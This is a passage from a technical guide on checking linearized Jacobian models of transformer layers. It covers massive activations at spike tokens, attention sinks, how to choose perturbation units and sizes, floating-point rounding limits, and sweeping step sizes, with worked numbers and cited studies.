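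In a real model, the path from a spike token is weaker than you would expect from its share of the attention. In the running example, normalization divides a change in the spike token's bulk by 46.4. If a later token gives the spike token 90% of its attention, the value path multiplies the original change by 0.9/46.4, or about 0.019, before W acts on it. An ordinary token with a root-mean-square value of 1 would have the same effect with about 2% of the attention. The key path also weakens when attention is very concentrated, because α(1 − α) falls from 0.25 at an even split to 0.01 when the spike token receives 99%. Small changes at a spike token may therefore have little effect on any one later token, but they reach every later token. These estimates don't apply to large changes such as removal.

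The detached Jacobian is simpler because it treats the attention weights as constants, but it can be wrong about whether a perturbation grows or shrinks. At one state in layer 23 of GPT-2 Medium, Do and Thai found a 47-dimensional subspace in which every small perturbation shrinks when the attention weights are frozen but grows when they vary with the input. They selected that state for detailed analysis, so it may not be typical. They also found directions with this reversal in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, though with only two prompts per model.

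We can see how much spike tokens contribute at a given layer by splitting the attention output at each token into the part from spike tokens and the part from all other tokens. Sun and colleagues (2024) used this split to find the nearly constant vector that spike tokens add to the attention output in LLaMA2-7B. A constant part cancels in F(x + δ) − F(x), so an ordinary token's response can look simple even though most of its attention goes to spike tokens.

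### Paths through several layers

In these models, a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a change that starts at the last token stays there. Multiplying the last-token Jacobians of successive layers therefore gives the exact linear response of that token's final state to the change. These Jacobians are the right choice for steering methods that intervene only at the last token, but their product omits every path that starts at an earlier token.

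The number of those paths grows with depth. Suppose there are three tokens and each layer averages every token with the ones before it. After one layer, each of the three tokens has a weight of 1/3 in the last token's state. After two layers, the weights are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, from first token to last. The product of the last-token Jacobians is 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.11, which is the correct weight for the last token but leaves out the 89% that comes from the first two.

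*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) uses this averaging model, with skip connections added, to explain why a model responds more strongly to the beginning and end of a text than to the middle. Chowdhury measured how strongly the final token's output depends on the input at each of 2,048 positions in Qwen2-0.5B. The most influential positions had about 100 times the effect of the least influential ones before training, and about 1,000 times afterwards. Early tokens thus have more influence even in an untrained model, so a strong response to a spike token at the start of a text isn't necessarily due to its massive activations. Comparing the spike token with the second or third token helps to separate the effect of position from that of the massive activations.

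*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) expands the product of full Jacobians into a sum over such paths, some direct and some passing through intermediate tokens. It justifies ignoring the details of the longer paths by assuming that they spread attention fairly evenly. Attention sinks clearly violate that assumption, so a test that spans several layers should run the model with all tokens present.

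Last-token Jacobians are also not enough once a steered model generates more text. The steered token then precedes the new tokens, and its altered key and value can affect all of them.

### Exact Jacobians computed without context

The exact Jacobians that Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed on WikiText samples cover every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. One of their measures is the condition number, which is a matrix's largest gain divided by its smallest. In Llama, with layers numbered from 0, the typical values were:

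| Layers | Condition number |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | about 10⁶ |
| 5 to 19 | 10² to 10³ |
| 20 to 31 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ |

In the late layers, a condition number of a million mostly reflects directions that the layer nearly erases, rather than extreme sensitivity. From the middle layers onwards, the largest gain stays fairly stable while the smallest falls sharply. This affects scoring because a perturbation in a nearly erased direction produces almost no true change, so the relative error, which is the remainder divided by that change, can be huge.

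The effective rank of 6.7 that they report for all 32 Llama layers together comes from the formula

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ²

where the σᵢ are the gains. They conclude that only about seven of 4,096 input directions survive to the end, which is stronger than the measure supports. Imagine a matrix that amplifies one direction 1,000 times and passes the other 4,095 unchanged. Its effective rank is 1.06, although nothing has been lost. A low effective rank shows that a few directions dominate the response, and the rest may still be large enough to matter.

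The same calculation on OLMo gave an effective rank of about 326 before training and 42 afterwards. This is about an eightfold fall, although Fernando and Guitchounts describe it as two orders of magnitude. The true fall may be larger, because they kept only 512 directions when multiplying the Jacobians, so the untrained value could not have exceeded 512. In another experiment, on Llama, they kept each Jacobian's eigenvalues but replaced the rest of its structure with random numbers of the same overall size. The effective rank rose from 7.1 to 216, which is good evidence that the low rank comes from something the model learned.

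All of these are single-token Jacobians. Each sample is the state of the last token from a real text, and each layer is run on that state alone. The token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1, no other tokens can act as attention sinks, and the query and key paths contribute nothing to the Jacobian. Attention reduces to the fixed linear map W, applied after normalization.

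This also affects the feed-forward network. In the real model, its input is the token's state plus a mixture of information from the whole text, but here it is the state plus the token's own value vector at full strength. The Jacobian is exact for the differentiated function, but even its feed-forward part is evaluated at a state the model would not normally reach. The size of the discrepancy depends on how much attention adds to the residual stream at that layer.

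Fernando and Guitchounts justify placing the token at position 0 by pointing out that position has no effect when a token attends only to itself. That is correct, but it doesn't address the missing context. They don't compare these Jacobians with ones computed in the full text, either in the paper or in its appendices.

The comparison between trained and untrained OLMo still holds for single-token Jacobians, because the setup was the same for both. Training clearly changed how each layer transforms a token on its own, but the results don't show that a model's response on real text is confined to a few directions. Restoring the context could raise or lower the effective rank. When only a few percent of a token's attention is on itself, its value path to itself is much weaker, which makes the attention step more like the identity. But the query path adds responses that single-token Jacobians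 lack.

To account for the context, one can keep the keys and values of the earlier tokens while differentiating with respect to the last token's state. Doing this for a few dozen of the same samples would show how much the context matters.

The first token is the only one in a text for which the single-token Jacobian is exactly right, because it can attend only to itself. A study of spike tokens at the start of a text can therefore use single-token Jacobians safely, as long as it measures only the first token's response. Fernando and Guitchounts sampled last tokens, which are rarely spike tokens.

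Forcing an ordinary token to attend only to itself may also make it behave more like a spike token. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that periods and newlines become spike tokens after attending mostly to themselves in the early layers, much as a first token does. The early-layer Jacobians in Llama could therefore partly describe a process that most last tokens never go through. This is speculative, but the comparison with full-context Jacobians would also test it.

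### Layers that create massive activations

In the Llama-type models discussed here, the few layers that create massive activations usually do so in the feed-forward network, which computes

FFN(x) = W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). SiLU(z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to 0 when z is large and negative. Both factors can grow with x, so their product can grow quadratically.

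For spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues (2026) show that the output at a massive coordinate k is approximately

λₖ(s · x)²

where s is a direction in the normalized input and λₖ is a large constant. The massive coordinates share nearly the same s, which explains why they become large together and keep an almost fixed ratio. Under the single-coordinate account of Mao and colleagues, one input coordinate plays the role of s.

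The function z·SiLU(z) is a simple stand-in for this process. It equals 0.16 at z = 0.5, which can represent an ordinary token, and 64.0 at z = 8, which can represent a spike token.

| | Value at z = 0.5 | Value at z = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.16 | 64.0 |
| Linear model made at 0.5 | 0.16 | 5.3 |
| Linear model made at 8 | −56.1 | 64.0 |

For a 10% change in z, each linear model is accurate to within about 6% of the true change at its own token but fails at the other. The model made at the ordinary token misses almost all of the massive activation, and the model made at the spike token gives an ordinary token a large value of the wrong sign. Averaging the two Jacobians would be no better, so the token types need separate linear models at this layer.

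*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that the normalization before the feed-forward network helps determine how large the network's output is. The gap between the first token and the others peaks in all three parts of the feed-forward network at once only in the layer where massive activations appear. Measuring that gap at each layer is therefore a useful second way to find the layer to test separately.

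A nonlinear feed-forward network isn't strictly necessary. Sun and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models with different designs and compared their largest activations:

| Design | Largest activation |
|---|---|
| Standard gated network | 3,818 |
| Older two-layer network (GeLU) | 3,369 |
| Single linear map | 688 |
| Attention only | 637 |

The last two designs built up their large values over many layers. In a model that does this, no single layer creates the massive activations, so each layer in the build-up needs its own test.

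### Layers that remove them

Cancelling the massive activations can take more than one late layer, and in several models attention takes part. Sun and colleagues (2026) traced both stages to particular steps, listed here with layers numbered from 1:

| Model | Layers | Created by | Removed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | Feed-forward, layer 2 | Feed-forward, layer 31 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | Feed-forward, layer 4 | Feed-forward, layer 39; attention, layer 40 |
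| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Feed-forward, layers 4 and 5 | Feed-forward, layer 27; attention, layer 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | Feed-forward, layer 5 | Feed-forward, layers 45 to 47; attention, layer 48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | Feed-forward, layer 7 | Feed-forward, layers 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | Feed-forward, layer 7 | Attention, layer 40 |

At a removing layer, a fitted linear map and a Jacobian can make very different predictions. Suppose both massive values in the running example reach this layer 5.5% above their averages, which puts the larger one at about 2,698. A map fitted over many tokens can describe the layer's contribution as −1 times the massive coordinate, so it predicts that the layer removes the whole 2,698. But normalization cancels nearly all of the common increase before the layer receives the state, so the layer subtracts only about its usual 2,557 and leaves about 141.

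The Jacobian at the spike token captures this, because the skip connection passes on the increase and the layer's contribution hardly changes. The fitted map has the wrong slope, even though it may explain nearly all the variance. These figures are calculated, not measured, but could easily be checked by scaling the massive values just before a layer that removes them and reading the same coordinates afterwards.

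### What to sample

A random sample of tokens will probably contain too few spike tokens to study. LLaMA2-7B typically has two in a text of 4,096 tokens, so a random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 61% chance of containing none. It's better to find the spike tokens first, then draw a fixed number of ordinary tokens from the same texts.

More texts don't always provide more distinct spike states. If every text begins with the same start-of-text marker, the marker has the same state in all of them because it attends only to itself. To get different states, one can use spike tokens at later positions, or leave out the marker and begin the texts with different words. A model whose training texts always included the marker may behave differently without it, so results without the marker belong in a separate group.

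For each layer, the test should also specify where the perturbation enters and where to read the output:

| Perturbed token | Output read at | What the response covers |
|---|---|---|
| Spike token | The same token | The layer's own processing of the spike token |
| Spike token | Later ordinary tokens | The value and key paths |
| Ordinary token | The same token | The response with attention sinks present |
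| Ordinary token | Later ordinary tokens | A comparison for the paths from the spike token |
| Ordinary token | An earlier spike token | Exactly zero |

The last row is a check on the code, since a later token can't affect an earlier one.

A reasonable choice of layers is one before the massive activations appear, every layer that creates or removes them, and several in between. Where a single step creates or removes them, testing attention and the feed-forward network separately shows which one causes the error. A linear model is most likely to fail at a spike token in the layers that create or remove massive activations, and averaging over all layers would hide a failure at only one or two of them.

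Context length also matters. Do and Thai prove that the query path can produce changes only along directions in which the attended tokens differ. Ten tokens give at most nine such directions per attention head, so a Jacobian computed on a short prompt can miss responses that appear in a longer one. To test whether the result depends on context length, one can cut the same texts to several lengths while keeping the perturbed token and the text just before it. If the first token is a spike token, it should stay in every version, because removing it would change the attention sinks as well as the length.

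## Choose the units and size of the perturbation

Moving the state by "1%" could mean 1% of the state's length, of an average token's length or of a coordinate's usual variation. At a spike token, these can differ by a factor of 30 or more. Researchers use six kinds of unit. In the formulas, x is the state, u is a direction of length 1, z is a vector of independent random numbers with standard deviation 1, and η, r, α, t and κ set the size of the perturbation.

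| Unit | Formula | What a massive coordinate does | When it is the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute length | δ = ru | Weakens the effect of a given length | Comparing directions at one state |
| Fraction of the state's length | δ = η‖x‖u | Makes the step very large relative to the bulk | Moving the normalized state equally far at every token |
| Standard deviations | δᵢ = ησᵢzᵢ | Inflates σᵢ if the sample mixes token types | Staying within natural variation |
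| Fraction of the previous layer's contribution c | δ = αc | Dominates c just after the layer that creates it | Predicting what happens if the previous layer is weakened or removed |
| Distance to another natural state x′ | δ = t(x′ − x) | Dominates if only one of the states is a spike token | Reusing a Jacobian at another input |
| Effect on the output | δ = ru, with r chosen to give an effect of κ | Makes steps very long where the response is weak | Comparing interventions with equal side effects |

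Figures below without a named source are calculations from the running example. In that example, a spike token has two coordinates with values of 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, and its other coordinates are about 1. Ordinary tokens have values of about 1 in every coordinate, so they have a length of 64.

### Absolute and relative length

The absolute length of a perturbation is hard to interpret without a typical distance at the same layer to compare it with. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) used steps of up to 101 at layer 6 of GPT-2 small and gave the average distance between two real states there, 81.59, as a reference. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports an average distance of about 40 at layer 1. A step of 40 is therefore about the average distance at layer 1 but only about half of it at layer 6. Absolute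 length is still fine for comparing directions at a single state, or for checking that the remainder shrinks with the square of the step.

Scaling a perturbation to the state's length changes typical coordinates by a much larger percentage at a spike token than at an ordinary one. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses this scaling for its random directions, adding α‖h‖u to each token's state h. In the running example, 1% of the spike token's length is 29.7. Isotropic noise (noise that favours no direction) of this length moves each coordinate by about 0.46, or 46% of a typical bulk value. At an ordinary token, the same rule changes a typical coordinate by 1%.

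Setting the perturbation to a fixed fraction of the state's length is still reasonable for testing how attention and the feed-forward network respond to equally large changes in their input. RMSNorm divides the spike token's perturbation by 46.4, so in both cases the normalized state moves by about 0.64, or 1% of its length. However, a perturbation this large replaces nearly half the spike token's bulk with noise, so it is a poor test of how the layer responds to realistic changes in that token.

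Many studies divide by an average over tokens instead. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reports the strength of a steering vector as

η = |α| m/r

where |α|m is the vector's length and r is the mean length of the states at that layer. Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, scale noise by the length of all the states together:

δ = η‖H‖_F ξ

Here H is the matrix of all the token states, and ξ is a random matrix with a Frobenius norm of 1.

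If a sequence has 128 tokens, one of them a spike token, its squared length is 8.81 million from the spike token plus 127 × 4,096 from the others. The total is 9.33 million, so the sequence has a length of 3,055. Noise of 1% then has a length of 30.5. Spread evenly over the 128 tokens, the noise has a length of 30.5/√128, or 2.7, per token. That is 4.2% of an ordinary token's length and 0.09% of the spike token's.

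| What the 1% refers to | Step at an ordinary token | Step at the spike token | Spike step as a share of the state | Spike step as a share of the bulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token's own length | 0.64 (1%) | 29.7 | 1% | 46% |
| The mean length over tokens | 0.87 (1.4%) | 0.87 | 0.03% | 1.4% |
| The length of the whole sequence | 2.7 (4.2%) | 2.7 | 0.09% | 4.2% |

The last row depends on the length of the text. For the 2,048-token sequences that Jing and colleagues use, 1% noise would be 1.4% of an ordinary token's vector length, or 3.6% if the bulk value is 0.3. They chose 1% to match the disturbance that pruning causes and applied it to several model families. In a model without massive activations, 1% noise would disturb ordinary tokens less relative to their vector length, so part of the difference between models could come from the choice of unit. Measuring the noise relative to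 the median token's vector length avoids this.

Another option is to rotate the state without changing its length. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, use

x(θ) = cos θ · x + sin θ · ‖x‖ u

where u is perpendicular to x. This keeps the RMSNorm divisor constant, so a change in the response can't come from rescaling. The angle is just another way to express a fraction of the state's length, however, and it has the same problem at spike tokens. Turning the running spike token by 10 degrees towards a bulk direction lowers the massive values by 1.5% but adds a vector eight times as long as the bulk. The rotation also shortens the original component of the state, and the local linear model should receive the full displacement, x(θ) − x, rather than only the added part.

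### Standard deviations and whitening

Measuring a perturbation in standard deviations compares its size with the variation the model normally encounters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports both the displacement along a steering direction in standard deviations and the total length of the change. Reporting both is useful because neither number determines the other.

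When a coordinate has massive activations, its standard deviation depends heavily on which tokens are sampled. Sun and colleagues (2024) measured the larger massive value at 2,556.8 ± 141.0. Pooling all tokens from 128-token texts gives the same coordinate a standard deviation of about 225, most of which comes from the gap between spike tokens and the rest. Adding 225 to that coordinate at an ordinary token would make an unremarkable value large enough to dominate the state. With 4,096-token texts, the pooled standard deviation falls to about 40, although the model hasn't changed. Standard deviations should therefore be computed from tokens of one type.

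Even then, perturbing each coordinate independently breaks the nearly fixed ratio between the massive values. Whitening corrects for such correlations. It uses the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together, and measures a perturbation's size as

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

*Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) gives the standard proof that whitened size equals ordinary length after a linear change of coordinates. For example, suppose the correlation between the two massive values is −0.99 (negative because their signs differ). Increasing both magnitudes by one standard deviation gives a whitened size of 1.0. Increasing one and decreasing the other by the same amounts gives 14, because natural states almost never change that way.

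A drawback of whitening is that directions with little variance dominate the result. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) finds this in embeddings from six encoders, where the length of a whitened embedding mostly measures its components outside the directions that carry meaning. A perturbation of moderate size in whitened units can also be tiny in the original units along a low-variance direction.

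Estimating a full covariance matrix for LLaMA2-7B requires well over 4,096 examples, and each text contains only one or two spike tokens. For these tokens, it is more practical to estimate the covariance of the massive coordinates alone, a 2 × 2 matrix in this model, and treat the other coordinates separately.

### Steps towards other states and layer contributions

A step towards another natural state preserves correlations, so we don't need to estimate them. Two spike tokens that differ by typical amounts are 248 apart in total, with differences of about 199 and 117 in their massive values and about 90 in their bulks. A spike token and an ordinary token are about 2,970 apart, and a step between them mostly removes or creates massive activations.

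Mixing the two types also distorts the average distance. In texts of 128 tokens with one spike token each, about 1.6% of random pairs contain exactly one spike token. The mean distance is then about 135, while the median is about 90. GPT-2 has massive activations at the first token, and Lee and Heimersheim, who used 128-token sequences, don't mention excluding it. Their average of 81.59 may therefore overstate the distance between two ordinary tokens.

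A step along x′ − x also partly erases the original state, because the direction contains −x. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that steps towards other real states had more effect than steps towards random ones, and interpreted this as the model responding more to meaningful directions. Lee and Heimersheim then tried differences between two other states, x₁ − x₂, which don't contain −x. The gap in effect between real states and random ones with the same covariance almost disappeared. Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier post expressing less confidence in its result.

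The direction x′ − x is still correct for testing whether a Jacobian can be reused at x′, because the linear model has to predict the effect of that displacement. To test sensitivity to natural variation in general, x₁ − x₂ is better.

The path between the states also matters, because a straight line can pass through unusually short vectors. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) point out in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* that a step of fixed length turns a short vector more than a long one, so LayerNorm responds more strongly there. They therefore move along an arc and adjust the vector's length gradually.

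Using the previous layer's contribution, c, as the unit keeps the perturbation in a direction that the next layer regularly receives. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) add αc to the next layer's input, with α between −1 and 1. Setting α = 1 doubles the contribution. Setting α = −1 removes it, which gives the next layer exactly the input it would receive if the previous layer were pruned.

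This unit works well on the plateau because layers there hardly change the massive values. It fails just after the layer that creates them, where c contains the massive activations. Setting α to 0.1 there changes the larger one by about 256, nearly two standard deviations, and setting α to −1 removes it.

Patrawala and colleagues report that the next layer's opposition to the previous one, measured by the cosine of the angle between their contributions, grows almost linearly with α. This does not test the local linear model, because even if the contribution changed exactly linearly, its cosine with a fixed vector would generally follow a curve.

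### Matching perturbations by their effect

Vectors of equal length can have very different effects depending on their direction. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* tested whether models could report where in a text someone had added a vector to their states. With random vectors of the same relative length as meaningful ones, Qwen was correct in 0.84% of trials, LLaMA in 6.71% and Gemma in none, all far below their rates with meaningful vectors.

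One response is to choose the length that produces a given change in the model's predictions. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which describes how much one probability distribution differs from another. For small steps, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

where J is the Jacobian from the perturbed layer to the model's final state, and H describes how the predictions respond to changes in that final state. To produce a divergence of κ along a direction u, the step must have length

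r = √(2κ/(uᵀGu))

With κ at 0.01, the step is 0.14 along a direction where uᵀGu is 1 and 14 along one where it is 0.0001. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) also sets the size of a steering vector by limiting the KL divergence. This is the right approach for comparing steering vectors at the same KL divergence.

Scaling each perturbation to produce the same output divergence is a poor default for testing a local linear model. The formula uses a Jacobian to set the perturbation's size, so an error in the linear approximation affects that size as well as the test result. Running the model at several lengths and measuring the divergence directly avoids this problem, but insensitive directions still get very long steps. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that sensitivity varied by a factor of up to about 70 between directions. Some directions could not reach a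 single shared threshold and others crossed it at tiny angles, so they had to set a separate threshold for each pair.

The spike token in the running example has the same problem. Per unit of length, normalization makes the response to scaling both massive values about 47 times weaker than the response to changing the bulk. To match the normalized effect of a bulk step of 6.4, the massive values need a combined step of about 300, or 10% of their size. That step is at the edge of the validity radius calculated earlier for normalization with a 10% tolerance, so a larger error for the massive values could come from the longer step alone.

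### Random directions rarely test massive coordinates

Isotropic noise has a second weakness that no choice of size can fix. On average, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions puts 2/4,096 of its squared length, or 0.05%, on two given coordinates. The chance that it puts at least 10% of its length there is

(1 − 0.01)^((4096 − 2)/2) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁹

or about one in 860 million. Drawing more random directions won't help.

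Making the noise larger doesn't help either. Isotropic noise needs a length of about 141 × 64, or 9,024, to move the larger massive value by one standard deviation. That is three times the length of the whole state and 141 times the length of the bulk, so the noise would swamp the bulk.

Averages can hide high sensitivity for the same reason. Suppose a layer responds ten times as strongly to each massive coordinate as to any other, and its responses to different coordinates are perpendicular. The root-mean-square response to isotropic noise would be only 2.4% higher than if all coordinates were equally sensitive. Low error on random noise therefore provides evidence about the other coordinates but almost none about the massive ones.

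Noise with the same covariance as real states is more realistic than isotropic noise, and Lee and Heimersheim found that it changes GPT-2's predictions more. But if the covariance matrix includes spike tokens, it can concentrate the noise along one direction. Delisle and Tan found that one direction held 97% of the variance of GPT-2's states in 128-token texts, so most of the squared length of such noise would lie along that direction, even when added to an ordinary token. Whether this happened in Lee and Heimersheim's experiment depends on whether their covariance included first tokens. Computing a separate covariance for each token type keeps spike tokens from affecting the noise added to ordinary tokens.

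Massive coordinates thus need perturbations of their own, both together and one at a time. Random noise can then cover the bulk.

### Rounding sets a lower limit

Computers store each number with limited precision, and the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. For a value between 2^k and 2^(k+1), the gap is

2^(k−m)

where m is the number of bits that store the fractional part (the mantissa). Most language models run in bfloat16 or float16, which use 16 bits per number, while float32 uses 32.

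| Format | Mantissa bits | Gap near 2,557 | Gap near 1,507 | Gap just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 16 | 8 | 0.0078 |
| float16 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.00098 |
| float32 | 23 | 0.00024 | 0.00012 | 0.00000012 |

These gaps show up in real models. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measured the smallest changes in a model's output scores when only the batch (the group of texts processed together) changed. They were 8 times larger in bfloat16 than in float16, and 8,192 times larger in float16 than in float32. These are exactly the ratios expected from the number of mantissa bits in each format.

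Rounding moves a number to the nearest representable value, so a stored value that changes by less than half the gap to the next one returns to where it started. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) gives the formula for bfloat16. In that format, rounding erases any change smaller than 8 in the larger massive value. The 1% isotropic noise from the first example moves each coordinate by about 0.46, so it changes nearly every bulk coordinate but leaves both massive ones unchanged. The model then looks completely insensitive to changes in the massive coordinates, because the test never changed them.

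Measuring the local slope described earlier requires a step of a small fraction of a standard deviation. For the larger massive value in LLaMA2-7B, 1% of a standard deviation is 1.41. Adding this step leaves the value unchanged in bfloat16 and increases it by 2 in float16, which would inflate the measured slope by 42%. LLaMA2-13B is harder to test because its massive values vary less. One standard deviation of its largest value is 14.6, less than twice the spacing between adjacent bfloat16 numbers at that magnitude.

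Rounding also affects the output. A typical step on the plateau changes the larger massive value in LLaMA2-7B by only about 3 to 26, judging by the range in Sun and colleagues (2026). In bfloat16, additions to it smaller than 8 are rounded away, so the plateau can look flatter than it would in exact arithmetic. If a perturbation pushes the sum past a rounding boundary, the output jumps by 16, which is two and a half times the size of a bulk perturbation of length 6.4.

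Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, observed both kinds of error in Llama-3.1-8B, even in float32, when they made extremely small changes to its input embeddings. Most steps changed nothing, so the median slope was zero, but occasional jumps raised the average slope into the millions. Along the most sensitive direction, the true gain was 615, but a single measurement gave more than 900. Averaging ten runs with a little added noise gave about 600. Averaging can therefore make a test with small steps usable, but taking a larger step in float32 is simpler.

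A perturbation that isn't lost to rounding must still be distinguishable from numerical noise. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, changed only the batch size and measured how far the last prompt token's state moved, relative to the state's norm.

| Model | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3% | 0.17% | No change in nearly all cases |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 0.13% | No change in nearly all cases |
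| Gemma-3-4B | 0.49% | Overflow | About 0.00005% |

In bfloat16, a deliberate perturbation of 1% is thus about as large as the accidental one caused by changing the batch size. The remainder is even harder to measure, because it is only a fraction of the response. Detecting a 1% error in the response to a 10% perturbation requires noise well below 0.1% of the state. By these figures, only float32 is precise enough, although a single layer would add less noise than the many layers that Khatri's measurements cover.

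Khatri found that this relative noise grows little with depth, with deeper layers typically 1.6 times as noisy as the third. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that the distance between bfloat16 and float16 states in TinyLlama grows from 0.002 at the start to 0.92 at the last layer. These distances are absolute, and the norm of the states usually grows with depth, so the two results may be compatible.

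Massive activations also make standard error bounds less informative. *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) bounds the rounding error of a function f by approximately

Lε‖x‖ + ε‖f(x)‖

where ε is the format's relative precision and L limits how much f can magnify a change. At the running spike token, ‖x‖ is 46 times the length of the bulk, so the bound is much larger than it would be without the massive values. But bulk coordinates are rounded at their own scale, and their input errors stay small. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models*, distinguish error relative to the whole vector from the largest relative error in any coordinate. The second measure suits this case better, since rounding a stored value to bfloat16 changes it by at most about 0.4%, whether it is massive or not.

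Jing and colleagues' smallest perturbations may be close to the rounding limit. At 0.01% of the sequence's length, each coordinate moves by roughly 0.0001, about the gap between adjacent float16 values at the median magnitude of 0.2. They report using float16, and Khatri's float16 noise is more than ten times as large as the perturbation. Rounding could therefore explain some of the growth through depth they found at this size. A fixed amount of noise would also produce the gradual transition between sizes that they argue rules out a numerical artefact, because the signal grows relative to the noise.

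A single layer is small enough to test in float32. A layer of LLaMA2-7B has about 200 million weights, which take up 0.8 gigabytes in that format. One can save the states from an ordinary run, convert them and the layer to float32, and compute both outputs with the same batch size. If float32 isn't an option, one should at least apply the linear model to the perturbation that remains after rounding, not the intended one.

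### A recommended default

The following sizes are a reasonable starting point for a layer on the plateau:

1. For the bulk, choose a random direction that leaves the massive coordinates alone, with a length of 10% of the bulk's length.
2. For the massive coordinates together, scale them all by the same factor, so that the largest moves by one standard deviation for that type of token.
3. For each massive coordinate alone, change it by one standard deviation and leave the others fixed.
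4. Run everything in float32, and report the absolute length, the fraction of the state's length and the distance that the normalized state moves.

In the running example, with learned scales of 1, these perturbations have the following sizes:

| Perturbation | Length | Share of the state's length | Movement of the normalized state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk of an ordinary token, 10% | 6.4 | 10% | 6.4 |
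| Bulk of the spike token, 10% | 6.4 | 0.2% | 0.14 |
| Both massive values, 5.5% | 163 | 5.5% | 0.08 |
| Larger massive value alone, 5.5% | 141 | 4.7% | 1.5 |

When the perturbation is measured as a fraction of the bulk's length, "10%" means the same relative change at spike tokens and ordinary ones, and massive activations can't inflate it. Outlier dimensions barely affect this unit. For example, a coordinate of 20 among 4,095 coordinates of about 1 makes the bulk 5% longer. A 10% step is only about 7% of the distance between two unrelated bulks, but it is far above float32 noise.

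For massive values, a standard deviation would be a better unit than a percentage, because a 5.5% change is typical in LLaMA2-7B but about five standard deviations in LLaMA2-13B. If the token is a fixed start-of-text marker, the value's standard deviation is zero, so one has to use a small percentage, such as 1%, and label the result as a response to a change that doesn't occur naturally.

The same bulk perturbation moves the normalized state 46 times as far at the ordinary token as at the spike token. To compare the nonlinearity of attention and the feed-forward network at the two tokens, one can add a run that moves the normalized states equally far. At the spike token this requires a bulk step of about 297, more than four times the length of the bulk, so the run tests the layer far outside its normal inputs.

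## Sweep the size and read the response curve

Each default size in the previous section is a single point, and a linear model can pass at one size but fail at half that size. For example, the function F(x) = x + x² − x³ has a slope of 1 at x = 0, so the linear model predicts that a step of r changes the output by r.

| Step size r | Response to +r | Remainder at +r | Response to −r | Remainder at −r |
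|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001001 | 0.000001 | 0.000999 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.000099 | 0.0099 | 0.000101 |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

At +1 the linear model is exactly right, but at +0.5 it misses a fifth of the true change. At −1 the response has the predicted size but the opposite sign. Seeing all of this requires a sweep over many sizes in both directions.

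### How to run a sweep

1. Fix a state x and a direction u of length 1, such as one of the recommended defaults.
2. Choose sizes r that double each time, from about 0.001% of the bulk's length to ten times its length. This takes about 20 sizes, or 40 runs of the layer with both signs.
3. For each r and −r, run the layer in float32 and record the response and the remainder:

   R(r) = ‖F(x + ru) − F(x)‖

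   E(r) = ‖F(x + ru) − F(x) − rJu‖

4. Plot both against r on logarithmic axes, with separate curves for the two signs and for the massive coordinates and the bulk.

On logarithmic axes, a quantity that grows as rⁿ is a straight line with slope n. For a smooth layer,

F(x + ru) − F(x) = rJu + r²q + smaller terms

where q is half the second derivative along u. The response should therefore have slope 1 at small sizes and the remainder slope 2. In the table, going from 0.001 to 0.01 multiplies the response by about 10 and the remainder by about 100.

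Both lines bend at large sizes, where higher-order terms start to matter. At small sizes they flatten at a floor set by rounding error. The remainder reaches its floor first because it is much smaller than the response. If a perturbation of relative size η leaves a remainder of about η² times the state's length, rounding hides the remainder below an η of roughly 0.02% in float32, 2% in float16 and 6% in bfloat16. A sweep in bfloat16 may therefore never show the remainder's slope of 2.

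### What other slopes mean

| Pattern at small sizes | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The remainder has slope 1 | The Jacobian is wrong, or the layer has a kink at x |
| The remainder has slope 0 | Rounding |
| The remainder has slope 3 | The quadratic term happens to vanish in this direction |
| The response has slope 2 | The Jacobian predicts no change in this direction |

Using both signs separates the two causes in the first row. The average

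(F(x + ru) + F(x − ru))/2 − F(x)

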